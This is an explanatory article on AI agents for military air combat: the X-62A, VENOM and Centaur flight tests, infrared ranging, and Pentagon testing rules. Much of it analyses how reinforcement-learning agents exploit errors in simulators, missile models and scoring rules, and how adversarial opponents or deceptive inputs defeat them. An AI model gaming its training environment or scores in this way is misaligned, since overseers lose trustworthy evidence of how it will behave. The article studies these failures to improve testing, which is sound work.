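An infrared search and track sensor detects the heat of an aircraft's engines and skin. TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’* explains that air forces want such sensors because they emit nothing that would warn the target, are not affected by radio jamming, and can find stealthy aircraft that reflect little radar energy.

The sensor measures the direction of the heat and its brightness, but not its distance. A faint source could be a small aircraft nearby or a large one far away. Watching the target for longer doesn't necessarily help. Suppose both aircraft fly straight at constant speeds. Seen from the X-62A, the target's position after time t is

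r + vt,

where r is its starting position and v is its velocity relative to the X-62A. A second target that started k times farther away and had k times the relative velocity would be at k(r + vt), which lies in exactly the same direction at every moment. No series of angles could distinguish the two.

The X-62A can distinguish between the two possible targets by maneuvering. If it departs from its straight path by d(t), the targets appear at r + vt − d(t) and k(r + vt) − d(t), which generally lie in different directions. For example, if the target is 20 nautical miles away and the X-62A shifts its path 3,000 feet to one side, the direction to the target changes by about 1.4°. An error of 0.1° in that change throws off the estimated distance by about 7%, or 1.4 nautical miles. The same angular error misplaces the target sideways by only about 210 feet.

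This method also assumes that the target keeps flying straight. If the target moves 1,000 feet in the same direction as the X-62A during the maneuver, the angle changes by a third less, and the calculation puts the target 30 nautical miles away instead of 20. Tracking software can improve the estimate by combining many measurements, but it still relies on an assumption about how the target is moving.

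Clouds can hide a target from an infrared sensor, and the aircraft's own body can block the view of a pod mounted underneath. An agent that depends on the pod may therefore have to avoid some turns to keep its target in view, as a human pilot does. The 2023 data link avoided these problems and kept working wherever the F-16 was.

It is unclear how much of this difficulty the HAVE HEAT agents faced. A laser rangefinder or a second aircraft's sensor could have supplied the distance, and the T-38 might have transmitted its position as a safety measure. Neither Lockheed nor the Air Force mentioned any of these or explained how the system estimated distance. An agent can also close on a target without knowing the distance, by steering so that the direction to the target stays constant as the two aircraft get closer. This puts it on a collision course, and many heat-seeking missiles home in much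 this way. But a fighter needs to know the distance to decide when to stop closing and turn into position.

Lockheed said that the pod tracked the T-38 and that the agent used "targeting information" from the pod. This suggests that the pod's software had already picked the jet out of the infrared image, so the agents probably didn't have to do that either. TWZ wrote that the X-62A's AI spotted and tracked other aircraft itself, which is more than Lockheed claimed.

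### How Lockheed trained the agents

Skunk Works, Lockheed's advanced projects division, produced the agents using a capability it calls "Supermassive." Skunk Works did not mention reinforcement learning in its announcement, and the best evidence that the agents were trained with this method comes from the division's earlier projects.

In one of these, Have Remy, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Skunk Works throughout 2025 on an agent that evaded missiles. *U.S. Air Force's X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin's Tactical AI*, from Army Recognition, reports that the agent was the first from Lockheed to control the X-62A. According to Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles*, Supermassive used graphics processors to run billions of simulated engagements overnight. Even one billion in 12 hours would be about 23,000 per second. Reinforcement learning typically uses this many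 trials, but a method modeled on evolution, like the one that tuned ALPHA in 2016, could also use them.

Skunk Works was working with reinforcement learning by then. Aviation Week's *Skunk Works Boss Details AI Approach For Air Combat* describes a 2024 series of tests with L-29 jet trainers in which Skunk Works planned to feed a human battle manager's decisions into reinforcement learning models. The HAVE HEAT agents were therefore probably trained with reinforcement learning, but this has not been confirmed.

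Before the Have Remy flights, engineers and students tested the agent in an F-16 simulator adjusted to match the X-62A's modified controls. In flight, the agent took over when the system signaled the launch of a simulated surface-to-air missile. Over more than 100 test points, it pulled just under 6 G, close to the aircraft's limit, and stayed above a minimum speed without the pilot having to intervene. James Wang, who sat in the front seat for one flight, called it "extremely nauseating" in an interview with Aerospace America.

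Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* claimed "robust sim-to-real transfer" for the agent. It also said that the company's engineers could reproduce in simulation what the agent had done in the air, then fix and test the software within hours. Army Recognition reports that the project developed algorithms to measure how closely the flights matched the simulations, but Lockheed has not published those measurements. Because the missile existed only in software, the flights could not show whether the agent's maneuvers would defeat a real one.

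Lockheed Martin had made a similar claim about earlier L-29 flights, reporting "clean" transfer of learned behaviors. Tom Schnell, whose University of Iowa laboratory took part, said in the company's announcement that the complete system had performed even better in flight than in simulation. This means that the simulator had not predicted the system's performance correctly.

### What Lockheed counted as an intercept

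Lockheed called the HAVE HEAT intercepts successful but did not define success. A "tactical intercept position" could mean any place from which the X-62A could have launched a missile, or a place close behind the T-38, which would require much more precise flying.

Lockheed also didn't say how many intercepts the agents attempted. If they attempted 27 and completed them all, their true success rate was probably at least 90% (at 95% confidence), assuming the attempts were independent and similar. If they needed 40 attempts to complete 27, they succeeded 68% of the time. The average of three or four completed intercepts per flight is consistent with both cases.

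It is also unknown whether the T-38 maneuvered to avoid the X-62A. Ron Fehlen, who heads Skunk Works, said the agents "executed combat‑critical maneuvers in real time", but he was describing the X-62A's flying. If the T-38 flew straight and level, it posed about the same tactical problem as Zombie, the simplest practice opponent in the AlphaDogfight Trials, and a short hand-written program could have steered the intercept. A T-38 that turned hard whenever the X-62A approached would have tested both the agent's tactics and the pod's tracking.

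The Air Force confirmed in a release carried by EIN Presswire that AI agents used live infrared data to direct the X-62A to intercept an airborne target in real time. The release does not give the number of intercepts or identify the target. *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (DefenseScoop, 2026) and *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) both link the figure of 27 to the Air Force, but TWZ traces it to Lockheed's announcement. Fehlen's statement that the tests showed AI could act on sensor data "effectively and reliably" is the assessment of Lockheed, which made both the agents and the sensor.

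The flights are good evidence that a sensor, an agent and automatic controls can work together on a fighter without a person in between. They provide little evidence of how well the agents would fight, because neither organization reported a simulated weapon shot or a comparison with human pilots.

### HAVE HOLIDAYS and the planned radar

The Test Pilot School ran a second set of tests, HAVE HOLIDAYS, in the same month. Engineers installed an agent from a company other than the aircraft's main contractor, added processors for analyzing sensor data, and tested rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within operating limits set by its user. The Air Force did not describe how these rules worked, but they are a form of run-time assurance if they override the agent's commands in flight.

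DefenseScoop reports that the school used the outside agent to evaluate the new rules. If so, HAVE HOLIDAYS went further than the Guardrails tests of 2024, in which a human pilot tried to break the X-62A's limits. But the Air Force's release lists the agent and the rules separately and doesn't say that they flew together. It also omits which limits the school set, how often the rules intervened and whether the agent ever broke them. The release describes the effort as a way to reduce technical risk before the aircraft's next upgrade, which suggests the main purpose was to check that the parts worked together.

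That upgrade will give the X-62A RTX's PhantomStrike radar, more computing power and modern data links. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program* reports that the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center is paying for it, and that the aircraft will then be able to test how agents work with combat systems and with other airborne agents. Lockheed expects to connect the aircraft to a mesh network, in which each aircraft can relay data for the others.

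The radar should help most with measuring distance, where the infrared pod is weakest. In the example above, the pod located the target to within about 210 feet from side to side but only to within 1.4 nautical miles in distance. Radar could measure the distance directly from the time its pulses take to return, even if the target were turning. It also measures closing speed from the change in the pulses' frequency. However, the X-62A would have to transmit to use its radar, which can reveal its position, and an enemy could try to jam the signal. An agent with both sensors would therefore have to handle conflicting measurements and might also have to decide when to transmit.

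### VENOM puts agents on ordinary F-16s

The Air Force has only one X-62A, which limits how many agents it can test and prevents it from flying several together. The Viper Experimentation and Next-gen Operations Model (VENOM) is meant to remove these limits by modifying six F-16s. The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026) reports that the first three arrived at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in April 2024 and the last in April 2025. Pilots began flying the modified aircraft in June 2026 to check their safety, and agents first controlled one in flight in July, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026).

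Several companies built the VENOM equipment under ACE. It includes connections to the flight controls and sensors, and an automatic throttle, because software cannot control the thrust of a standard F-16. DARPA (2026) says a pilot can use a switch to hand control to the agent or take it back. A pilot will always be aboard to monitor the agent, and other hardware is supposed to keep the agent from exceeding the aircraft's limits. The Aviationist identifies the jets as single-seat F-16Cs, so one pilot has to do the monitoring that two people shared in the X-62A.

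VENOM could be a stricter test of what an agent learned in simulation because its F-16s, unlike the X-62A, do not imitate a model. The VENOM equipment leaves the F-16's core software unchanged, so the aircraft should respond much like any other F-16. If an agent's simulator got those responses wrong, the agent would have to handle the difference itself, unless the VENOM interface corrected for it.

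Public accounts of the July flights do not yet describe that test. DARPA announced that an agent had autonomously controlled the aircraft's flight, but did not say what maneuvers it flew, who made the agent or how the agent had learned. It reported no opponent or simulated combat. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) likewise describes only a check of the modified aircraft followed by flights under an agent's control.

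The VENOM simulations had gone much further. MilitarySpot reported that they began in 2024 with one-on-one fights and had progressed to two-on-two, within and beyond visual range. DARPA plans a similar progression in the air. Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland, who took over the follow-on program in July 2026, said in Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US* that the tests would move from single aircraft to several flying together.

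### AIR and combat beyond visual range

Highland's program, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), is DARPA's successor to ACE. It aims to develop agents for fights between groups of aircraft that are too far apart to see each other, using the VENOM F-16s first and an uncrewed combat aircraft later. DARPA asked for proposals in late 2022, and Trimble's *DARPA Moves Autonomous Air Combat To Beyond Visual Range* put the program's value at $70 million. Trimble's *EpiSci/PhysicsAI Named First Winner Of DARPA Air Autonomy Program* reported the first confirmed award, to a team of EpiSci and PhysicsAI, which had both supplied agents for the first X-62A flights.

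DARPA's *AIR* lists sensors, larger engagements, changing conditions and deception among the "previously avoided research dimensions" that agents must handle before they are useful in combat. The AlphaDogfight Trials avoided all four, and the 2023 flights avoided most of them.

One of AIR's two technical goals is to build fast models that represent their own uncertainty and improve with more data. Representing uncertainty could change what an agent learns. Suppose a simulator treats a missile as certain to hit from within 30 miles and certain to miss from farther away. An agent will learn that a shot from just inside 30 miles is as good as any. If the designers are unsure of the missile's range, they could draw it for each fight from a normal distribution with a mean of 30 miles and a standard deviation of 3. The same shot would then hit about 50% of the time, compared with 84% from 27 miles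 and 98% from 24. The agent would have to weigh a better shot against the danger of getting closer to the enemy.

This resembles the domain randomization described earlier, except that the model is supposed to estimate its uncertainty from data and reduce it as flights provide more data. The other goal is to develop methods for several agents to coordinate as the situation changes. The original solicitation, quoted by DefenseScoop (2022), called for agents that work with real sensors, weapons and electronic warfare, which includes jamming and deceiving an enemy's sensors.

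AIR's public results do not yet meet these aims. When DARPA announced the VENOM flights, James Valpiani, who had left the Test Pilot School to manage AIR and did so until July 2026, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well AI performs in combat beyond visual range and whether it can be trusted there. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, published around September 2026, still described combat beyond visual range as the next step.

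### Centaur on the Gripen E

Saab and the German company Helsing had already flown an agent against a crewed fighter beyond visual range in 2025. Helsing's agent, Centaur, controlled Saab's Gripen E fighter in three flights, the first on May 28. On the third, on June 3, it faced a crewed Gripen D, according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025). Centaur chose and flew the Gripen E's maneuvers, then cued that aircraft's pilot to fire simulated missiles. Nordic Defence Sector reports that a safety pilot was ready to take over.

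The team varied the starting distance, speed and angle between the aircraft. About ten months before HAVE HEAT, Centaur received target data from the Gripen E's own sensors. Both aircraft also received information from an airborne early-warning aircraft. In some fights, the team switched off the command-and-control data to see how Centaur performed without it. Those fights, at least, tested sensing more realistically than the 2023 dogfights did. But Saab has not said which sensors tracked the Gripen D, how often they lost it, or whether that aircraft used jamming or other deception.

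According to Gandhi's *Saab and Helsing test AI agent ‘Centaur’ in Gripen E*, Reuters called the Centaur trial the first publicly known test of AI beyond visual range in a warplane that was not a test aircraft. Agents had already flown the X-62A, a test aircraft, in beyond-visual-range fights in December 2022, although against a simulated enemy.

The evidence that Centaur was trained with reinforcement learning is stronger than for the HAVE HEAT agents, though it comes from the developer. According to Helsing's website, as cited by GovConExec, the agent used reinforcement learning and accumulated more than 500,000 simulated flight hours to reach human-level performance. Antoine Bordes, a Helsing vice president, said the agent had about 50 years of experience at the time of the third flight, gained in a few hours. Fifty years of continuous flying would be about 438,000 hours, so the two figures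 roughly agree.

Saab did not publish who won the fights. Marcus Wandt, a Saab executive and test pilot, said it was "not a given" that a human pilot would beat an opponent supported by AI. Saab has an interest in the technology, and a single flight against a crewed aircraft, with no published scores, is too little evidence to confirm his opinion.

On November 3, 2026, Saab announced that it had also flown its own agent on a Gripen E in beyond-visual-range scenarios. Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* reports that the agent trained in simulation before controlling the aircraft in flight. Neither this article nor RBC-Ukraine's *Saab протестировала собственные ИИ-агенты в управлении истребителем Gripen E* identifies an opponent or gives a result, so the evidence is weaker than for Centaur's third flight.

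The reported amounts of training also vary widely. RBC-Ukraine mentions millions of simulated flight hours, while Peter Nilsson, who leads Saab's advanced programs, said that a new Swedish supercomputer could generate the equivalent of a billion pilot hours in one hour. Nilsson was presumably describing the computer's capacity, not the training of the agent that flew. He was more cautious about the result, saying in Dagens PS's *Därför satsar Saab på AI i Gripen* that the harder question was how to turn a successful flight into a reliable capability that keeps improving.

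### A Chinese claim from 2023

In 2023, a team at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center also claimed a live win, reporting that a small drone flown by onboard AI had beaten another drone that a person flew by remote control. The claim is plausible but rests on the developers' own account. It is weak evidence of how an agent would do against a crewed fighter, because a pilot on the ground cannot look around or feel the aircraft move as a pilot in a cockpit can, and may see the fight with a delay.

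## Which simulator-exploitation risks remain in late 2026

Flight tests since 2022 have reduced some simulator-exploitation risks much more than others. An agent that relies on an error in the aircraft model will probably fly badly in a real aircraft, where engineers can see the problem. But flight tests usually also rely on models of missiles, jammers and enemies, so an agent that exploits errors in those may do as well in the test as in the simulator. By late 2026, developers were moving to fights beyond visual range, where the outcome depends mainly on such models.

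### What a flight test can detect

Suppose a simulator understates by 1 foot per second every second how quickly a fighter loses speed in a hard turn. After ten seconds, the real aircraft will be 10 feet per second slower than predicted and about 50 feet behind its predicted position. Test aircraft record their speed and position, so engineers can measure the error. They have to compare short stretches of flight, because small differences grow quickly in a dogfight. For example, they can start the simulator from a recorded state, give it the recorded commands, and check where it puts the aircraft a few seconds later.

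Flight tests can reveal simulator errors only in the conditions that the aircraft flew. Lockheed Martin's missile-evading agent pulled just under 6 G in 2025, so those flights could not have exposed an error that appears only at 9 G. The X-62A can also hide an error because it can imitate the model that an agent trained on, which VENOM's ordinary F-16s cannot do.

When a practice shot uses a modeled missile, there is no real missile flight to measure. If the computer that scores the shot uses the same missile model as the training simulator, the same error affects both results, so the sim-to-real gap will look small even if the model is badly wrong.

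| Part of the simulation | What a practice fight uses | Would an error show up? |
|---|---|---|
| Aerodynamics, engine, control delays | The real aircraft | Usually, in the conditions flown |
| The agent's own sensors | Real sensors or a data link | Only with real sensors, and for the targets flown |
| The agent's missiles and gun | A computer model | Only if the model is different from the one used in training |
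| Enemy missiles | A computer model based on intelligence | Rarely |
| Jamming and deception | Friendly equipment, software or nothing | Only for the methods imitated |
| Enemy tactics | Friendly pilots or other agents | Only for the tactics they try |

A flight test can reveal some dangers that a scoring rule leaves out, such as the excessive closing speed pilots noticed in Shield AI's agent. But it cannot show what an agent would do in a war where training rules no longer applied.

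*Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) describes how ACE prepared its agents for flight. The teams started with software-only simulation, then ran simulations that included real hardware and tests with computer-generated forces before flying the agents. Real equipment gradually replaced simulated equipment, but the weapons were still simulated in the final dogfights.

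According to Search, the build-up gave every team a fixed set of observations, actions and tasks. This makes flights safer and agents easier to compare, but it also means the tests could not show how much an agent depended on any of them. For example, an agent that always received its opponent's position, in simulation and in flight, might be unable to fight without it.

Real sensors go wrong in ways that a data link does not. According to Search, radar warning receivers can report threats that aren't there, and infrared sensors can lose a target that does not stand out against the sky. An aircraft that loses satellite navigation may accumulate 0.8 nautical miles or more of position error every hour. The infrared intercepts of April 2026 exposed agents to some of these problems, but the target was a friendly T-38. An enemy fighter would look different to the sensor and might try to deceive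 it.

### Fights decided by missiles

A gun fight depends heavily on maneuvering, which flight tests check well. Maneuvering matters less beyond visual range, where pilots avoid hard turns to save speed and altitude. *BVR Gym* (Scukins, Klein and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets its agent choose only a heading, an altitude and a throttle setting, while an autopilot flies the aircraft. How far each missile can reach and which side detects the other first matter most in such a fight.

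Outsiders can't reliably check how accurately a simulator models missiles and radars, because governments keep their performance secret. Scukins and colleagues, three of whom worked at the fighter manufacturer Saab, based their simulated missile on public estimates and cited Wikipedia's article on the AIM-120, a US long-range missile. They also assumed the agent always knew where the enemy aircraft was. They warn that small changes in equipment performance may drastically change the outcome of a fight. A military developer has much better data on its own side's missiles but has to estimate the performance of the enemy's from intelligence.

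Real combat provides few chances to correct simulator errors. *Ready, Fire, Aim*, by Browne, Harp and two other US Air Force officers, notes that the last two documented US air-to-air kills of crewed fighters were in 1999 and 2017. Much of what air forces believe about long-range combat therefore comes from simulation.

A small example shows how an agent could learn the wrong tactic from a missile model. Suppose it earns 1 point for shooting down its opponent and loses 1 point if it is shot down itself. It can fire from 40 miles and turn away, or close to 20 miles before firing. The simulator is nearly right about the closer shot but greatly overstates the missile's chance of hitting from far away:

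| | Fire from 40 miles | Fire from 20 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a hit in the simulator | 65% | 80% |
| Actual chance of a hit | 25% | 75% |
| Chance of being shot down | 5% | 25% |
| Expected reward in the simulator | 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.60 | 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55 |
| Actual expected reward | 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20 | 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50 |

Training will favor the long shot, although the closer one is much better in reality. If a flight test uses the simulator's missile model to score shots, about 65% of the agent's long shots will count as hits, the same as in simulation, and the agent will appear to have transferred perfectly to the air.

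A much smaller error could have the same effect. Given the actual figures for the closer shot, the long shot is better only if it hits more than 55% of the time. If it really hits 54% of the time, the simulator's 65% is only 11 points too high, but the agent still picks the worse tactic.

Even a model that is right on average can mislead an agent, because training steers the agent toward the errors in its favor. Suppose each of ten kinds of shot really hits 50% of the time, and the model's estimates vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the agent picks the shot with the highest estimate, that estimate will be about 65% on average. With 100 kinds of shot, it will be about 75%.

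Air forces fire real missiles at uncrewed target aircraft and can use the results to correct a model. In the example, ten firings from 40 miles would average two or three hits instead of the six or seven the simulator predicts, which would probably expose the error. The difference between 54% and 65% is much harder to detect. An 80% chance of noticing it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would require about 120 firings, and the result would apply only to shots from similar ranges, speeds and altitudes.

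Test shots from the positions the agent chooses most often would help, because its training has already searched for places where the model overstates the missile's performance. A cheaper check is to score the agent's practice shots with a missile model that a different team built from different data. If the two models disagree, at least one is wrong, but even if they agree, they could share a mistake, especially about an enemy missile that neither team has been able to test.

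Errors in how a simulator models enemy missiles affect how an agent learns to defend itself. Suppose a missile is 11 nautical miles behind a fleeing aircraft and flies 1,500 feet per second faster. In the simulator, the missile can keep this speed advantage for 40 seconds, so it gains 60,000 feet and falls just over a nautical mile short. If the real missile can keep it for 45 seconds, it gains 67,500 feet and hits. An agent that learned in the simulator to turn away at the last safe moment would be shot down.

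An agent's reward affects how exposed it is to such errors. In the missile-evasion tasks of Scukins and colleagues, the reward was the agent's smallest distance from the missile, or zero if the missile hit, which encouraged the agent to escape by as wide a margin as possible. An agent rewarded only for surviving and shooting down its opponent has less incentive to leave a margin, because extra time spent attacking may help it win.

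The reward can also come from a model. *Autonomous Agent for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2023) proposed training an agent in a Brazilian Air Force simulator to choose among tactics such as firing, aborting and helping to guide a missile in flight. Its reward would be an index that estimates the probability of success in a defensive mission. This could give the agent useful feedback in a long fight, but training would also steer it toward any situation where the index overestimated that probability. Dantas and colleagues hoped to compare the agent with real pilots in the same simulation. That could reveal weak tactics, but not errors in the missile model, because both sides would use the same one.

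### What researchers have measured

Most published research is poorly suited to finding these errors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) compared 22 studies, ten of which concerned combat beyond visual range. Half of the 22 did not model radar, and only six released their code, so outsiders cannot inspect most of the simulators for flaws that an agent might exploit.

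Even a study that includes radar may give its agent perfect information. Several studies using WUKONG, a closed simulator for long-range combat, let the agent see its opponent at all times and used radar only to lock on and guide missiles. Pierron and Lahire also found that researchers often match identical aircraft against each other and assume that teammates can communicate perfectly. They argue that more precise sensor models would make agents better suited to real aircraft, but that secrecy limits how realistic open research can be. Lahire works for Dassault Aviation, which builds French fighters, so this criticism comes partly from industry.

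Some researchers have given their agents less perfect information. One study in the survey, by Bae and colleagues, gave its agent a forward-facing radar whose errors grew with distance, and a network with memory to combine uncertain measurements over time. Another, by Kong and colleagues, limited radar range to 20 nautical miles and communication between teammates to 6,000 feet.

Training with noisy target positions helps, but pilots also face other kinds of sensor error. Browne and colleagues describe displays that show friendly aircraft as enemies, show tracks where no aircraft exist, and fail to show aircraft that are there. An agent that has only trained with noisy positions has learned that every track belongs to a real aircraft. It might waste a missile on a false track or turn its tail toward an enemy that its sensors have missed.

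The survey does not report how much any agent's win rate fell when researchers added noise or changed its opponents. Researchers could measure this in simulation by training one agent with perfect information and another with imperfect sensors, then testing both under both conditions. If an agent normally won 70% of its fights, they would need about 350 fights under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 60%. That many fights would be easy to run in a simulator but not in a flight test program.

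The losses could be large. In the *BVR Sim* experiment described earlier, the wrong controller settings alone cut an agent's win rate by more than two-thirds. Browne and colleagues cite a program for detecting breast cancer whose accuracy dropped from 93% to 70% when researchers moved it to another hospital, because of differences in lighting, patients and photography. That program classified images, so we can't infer much about a fighter agent from the size of its loss. But it shows that a system can fail because of differences its developers did not think to test.

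### Opponents that self-play does not produce

If no version of an agent uses a certain tactic during self-play, the agent may never learn to counter it, however many fights it wins.

The best-known demonstration involves the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, which is considered superhuman. The program did not play Go well in general, but it won by leading KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudged. People were later able to copy the method. Browne and colleagues, who cite this research, report that KataGo lost more than 97% of its games to adversarial strategies, but they attribute those wins to amateur players instead of the program.

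KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, as many air combat agents do. It had exact rules and perfect information about the board, so its weakness did not come from a bad simulator. A fighter agent could have the same kind of weakness even if every missile and sensor model were accurate. A league like the one Heron used for Falco offers some protection, but it covers only the styles that its designers and the learning algorithm produce.

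A few live fights are unlikely to reveal such a weakness. Suppose one pilot in 20 flies in a way that would defeat the agent. A test with five randomly chosen pilots would include no such pilot 77% of the time, compared with 8% for a test with 50. More fights with the same five pilots would help only if one of them changed tactics.

The danger may be smaller than the Go result suggests, because Wang and colleagues could train their program against KataGo itself over many games, while an enemy might see an agent fight only a few times. But if hundreds of aircraft carry the same software, an enemy that steals it or learns from early encounters could exploit the same weakness in all of them.

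Developers can run this kind of search before an enemy does by freezing an agent, training a new opponent only to beat it, and seeing how the opponent wins. They would then need to check whether the winning tactic is physically possible, because the opponent can exploit the simulator too. The public accounts of ACE do not describe such a test.

### The skeptics and the optimists

Browne and colleagues published the most detailed skeptical case in the Air Force journal *Æther* in summer 2025. Three of the four have degrees from the Test Pilot School. They criticize the Air Force's plan to buy about 1,000 uncrewed jets, known as collaborative combat aircraft. They argue that the aircraft would need a kind of autonomy nobody has demonstrated, because AI systems perceive the world unreliably, lack training data from real wars, and are easy to deceive.

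Browne and colleagues object that the ACE agents relied on a data link for perception. They also dispute the Air Force's statement that nobody touched the X-62A's controls during Frank Kendall's flight in May 2024. They report that the agents flew only parts of the flight, and that the aircraft could not take off, set up a dogfight, end it safely or land on its own. The Air Force changed its press release after the researchers asked about it.

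Their argument about data applies most directly to simulator exploitation. Developers often generate more data in simulation because combat data is scarce, but Browne and colleagues argue that simulated data contains only the variables and interactions that somebody thought to include. Randomizing the simulator adds variety but cannot add a weapon or tactic that intelligence agencies have missed. In the missile example above, an agent trained with hit probabilities from 60% to 70% for the long shot would still be unprepared for 25%.

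The evidence cited for deception comes mostly from image recognition. In one experiment, small stickers made a program read a stop sign as a speed limit sign with more than 90% confidence. In another, changes too small for a person to notice made programs misidentify military vehicles in radar images up to 64% of the time, even though the attackers did not know how the programs worked. An agent that receives targets from such a program could maneuver well but against the wrong aircraft.

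They also reject the Air Force's fallback of keeping each uncrewed aircraft under the control of a nearby pilot, because an enemy could then remove several aircraft from a fight by jamming their communications or shooting down that pilot. They question whether the studies behind the plan assumed simulated drones with few of these problems. If so, the Air Force could make a mistake similar to the agent's by choosing a force because it does well in a simulation that unrealistically favors it.

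Parts of the article's case are too strong. It calls the three problems "closer to insurmountable barriers than mere technical hurdles", but examples of failed systems do not show that better ones are impossible. It cites self-driving cars as a warning and says that Waymo had not successfully deployed fully autonomous vehicles, although Waymo was by then carrying paying passengers without a driver in several US cities. It also says that the pilot in the AlphaDogfight Trials had none of the agent's information, but his display gave him some of it. The infrared intercepts of 2026 came after the article and answered a small part of its objection about perception.

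Their recommendations do not depend on these claims. They want the Air Force to keep such systems in research and testing until the systems prove useful in realistic combat scenarios, and to buy only enough early aircraft for experiments. This makes sense even if the problems turn out to be solvable, because nobody yet knows how long solving them will take.

Beyond visual range, a computer would calculate distances, speeds and weapon ranges faster than a pilot, but speed doesn't help if the missile ranges it uses are wrong. JAPCC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written by a Spanish fighter pilot at a military research center in Germany, suggests that a pilot might have done even worse against AI at these distances because both sides must calculate quickly. It adds that AI could run huge numbers of simulations to prepare for unexpected enemy tactics, but it also says that the accuracy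 of human judgments about an enemy will affect the tactics AI produces.

Since 2022, ACE's managers and the companies involved have corrected their software after flights and brought the tests steadily closer to combat, without a reported accident. This record is a good reason to expect further progress on flying and sensing, where tests quickly reveal mistakes. It gives less reason for confidence about missiles and enemy behavior, because developers cannot correct errors their tests do not reveal.

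AIR's planned models, which are meant to represent their own uncertainty, address this more directly. They will help only if the uncertainty range is wide enough to include the true values, which for enemy weapons again depends on intelligence about them.

### What the Pentagon requires of testing

The main US policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The latest public version took effect on January 25, 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The directive defines autonomous weapons as those that can select and attack targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous weapons as those that attack only targets a person has selected. Because it covers both, an armed fighter agent would need testing under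 it even if a pilot chose the targets.

The directive requires realistic testing during development and under operational conditions. The tests must give enough confidence that a weapon will work as expected in a realistic environment against an adaptive enemy using practical countermeasures. If developers change the system, testers have to check that its critical safety features still work. This matters for learned agents because retraining an agent to fix one problem can change its behavior in unrelated situations.

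These requirements address the right risks, but the directive does not specify a number of tests, a minimum success rate, or how to test against an enemy that adapts. A practice fight against a cooperative pilot, scored by the missile model used in training, would not be convincing evidence under this standard. Stronger evidence would include live missile firings from positions the agent prefers, jamming that its developers did not choose, and opponents who have had time to study the agent.

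Nobody has published such evidence for an agent that learned air combat in simulation. The programs may still be following the rules, because the X-62A and VENOM flights are research with simulated weapons, and the military may keep relevant results secret. But outsiders cannot tell how a learned agent would satisfy the directive before the Air Force armed it.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also gave early September as the deadline. The new version was still not public at the end of September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian report based on the *Washington Post*.

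The new version could be weaker. Adevărul reports that in September the United States and Russia had several provisions removed from a draft UN text on autonomous weapons, including a requirement that the weapons work predictably and safely. The 2023 directive contained provisions similar to some of those removed. The Pentagon could still keep its testing requirements, since a country's position on an international agreement does not determine its own rules.

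Another Pentagon initiative would use results from competitions, exercises and combat to decide which autonomous weapons the military expands and which it cuts, according to a letter of October 19, 2026, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Competitions and exercises can reward an agent for exploiting a scoring rule, just as a simulator can. Combat tests models of missiles and enemy tactics against reality, but by then an error could kill people.

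Errors that survive testing would have to be found in use, which requires monitoring after deployment. For a report published on October 14, 2026, the US Government Accountability Office surveyed ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six had identified risks in operational use. The survey covered tasks such as identifying targets and improving tactical decisions, but KJZZ does not say whether it included an air combat agent.
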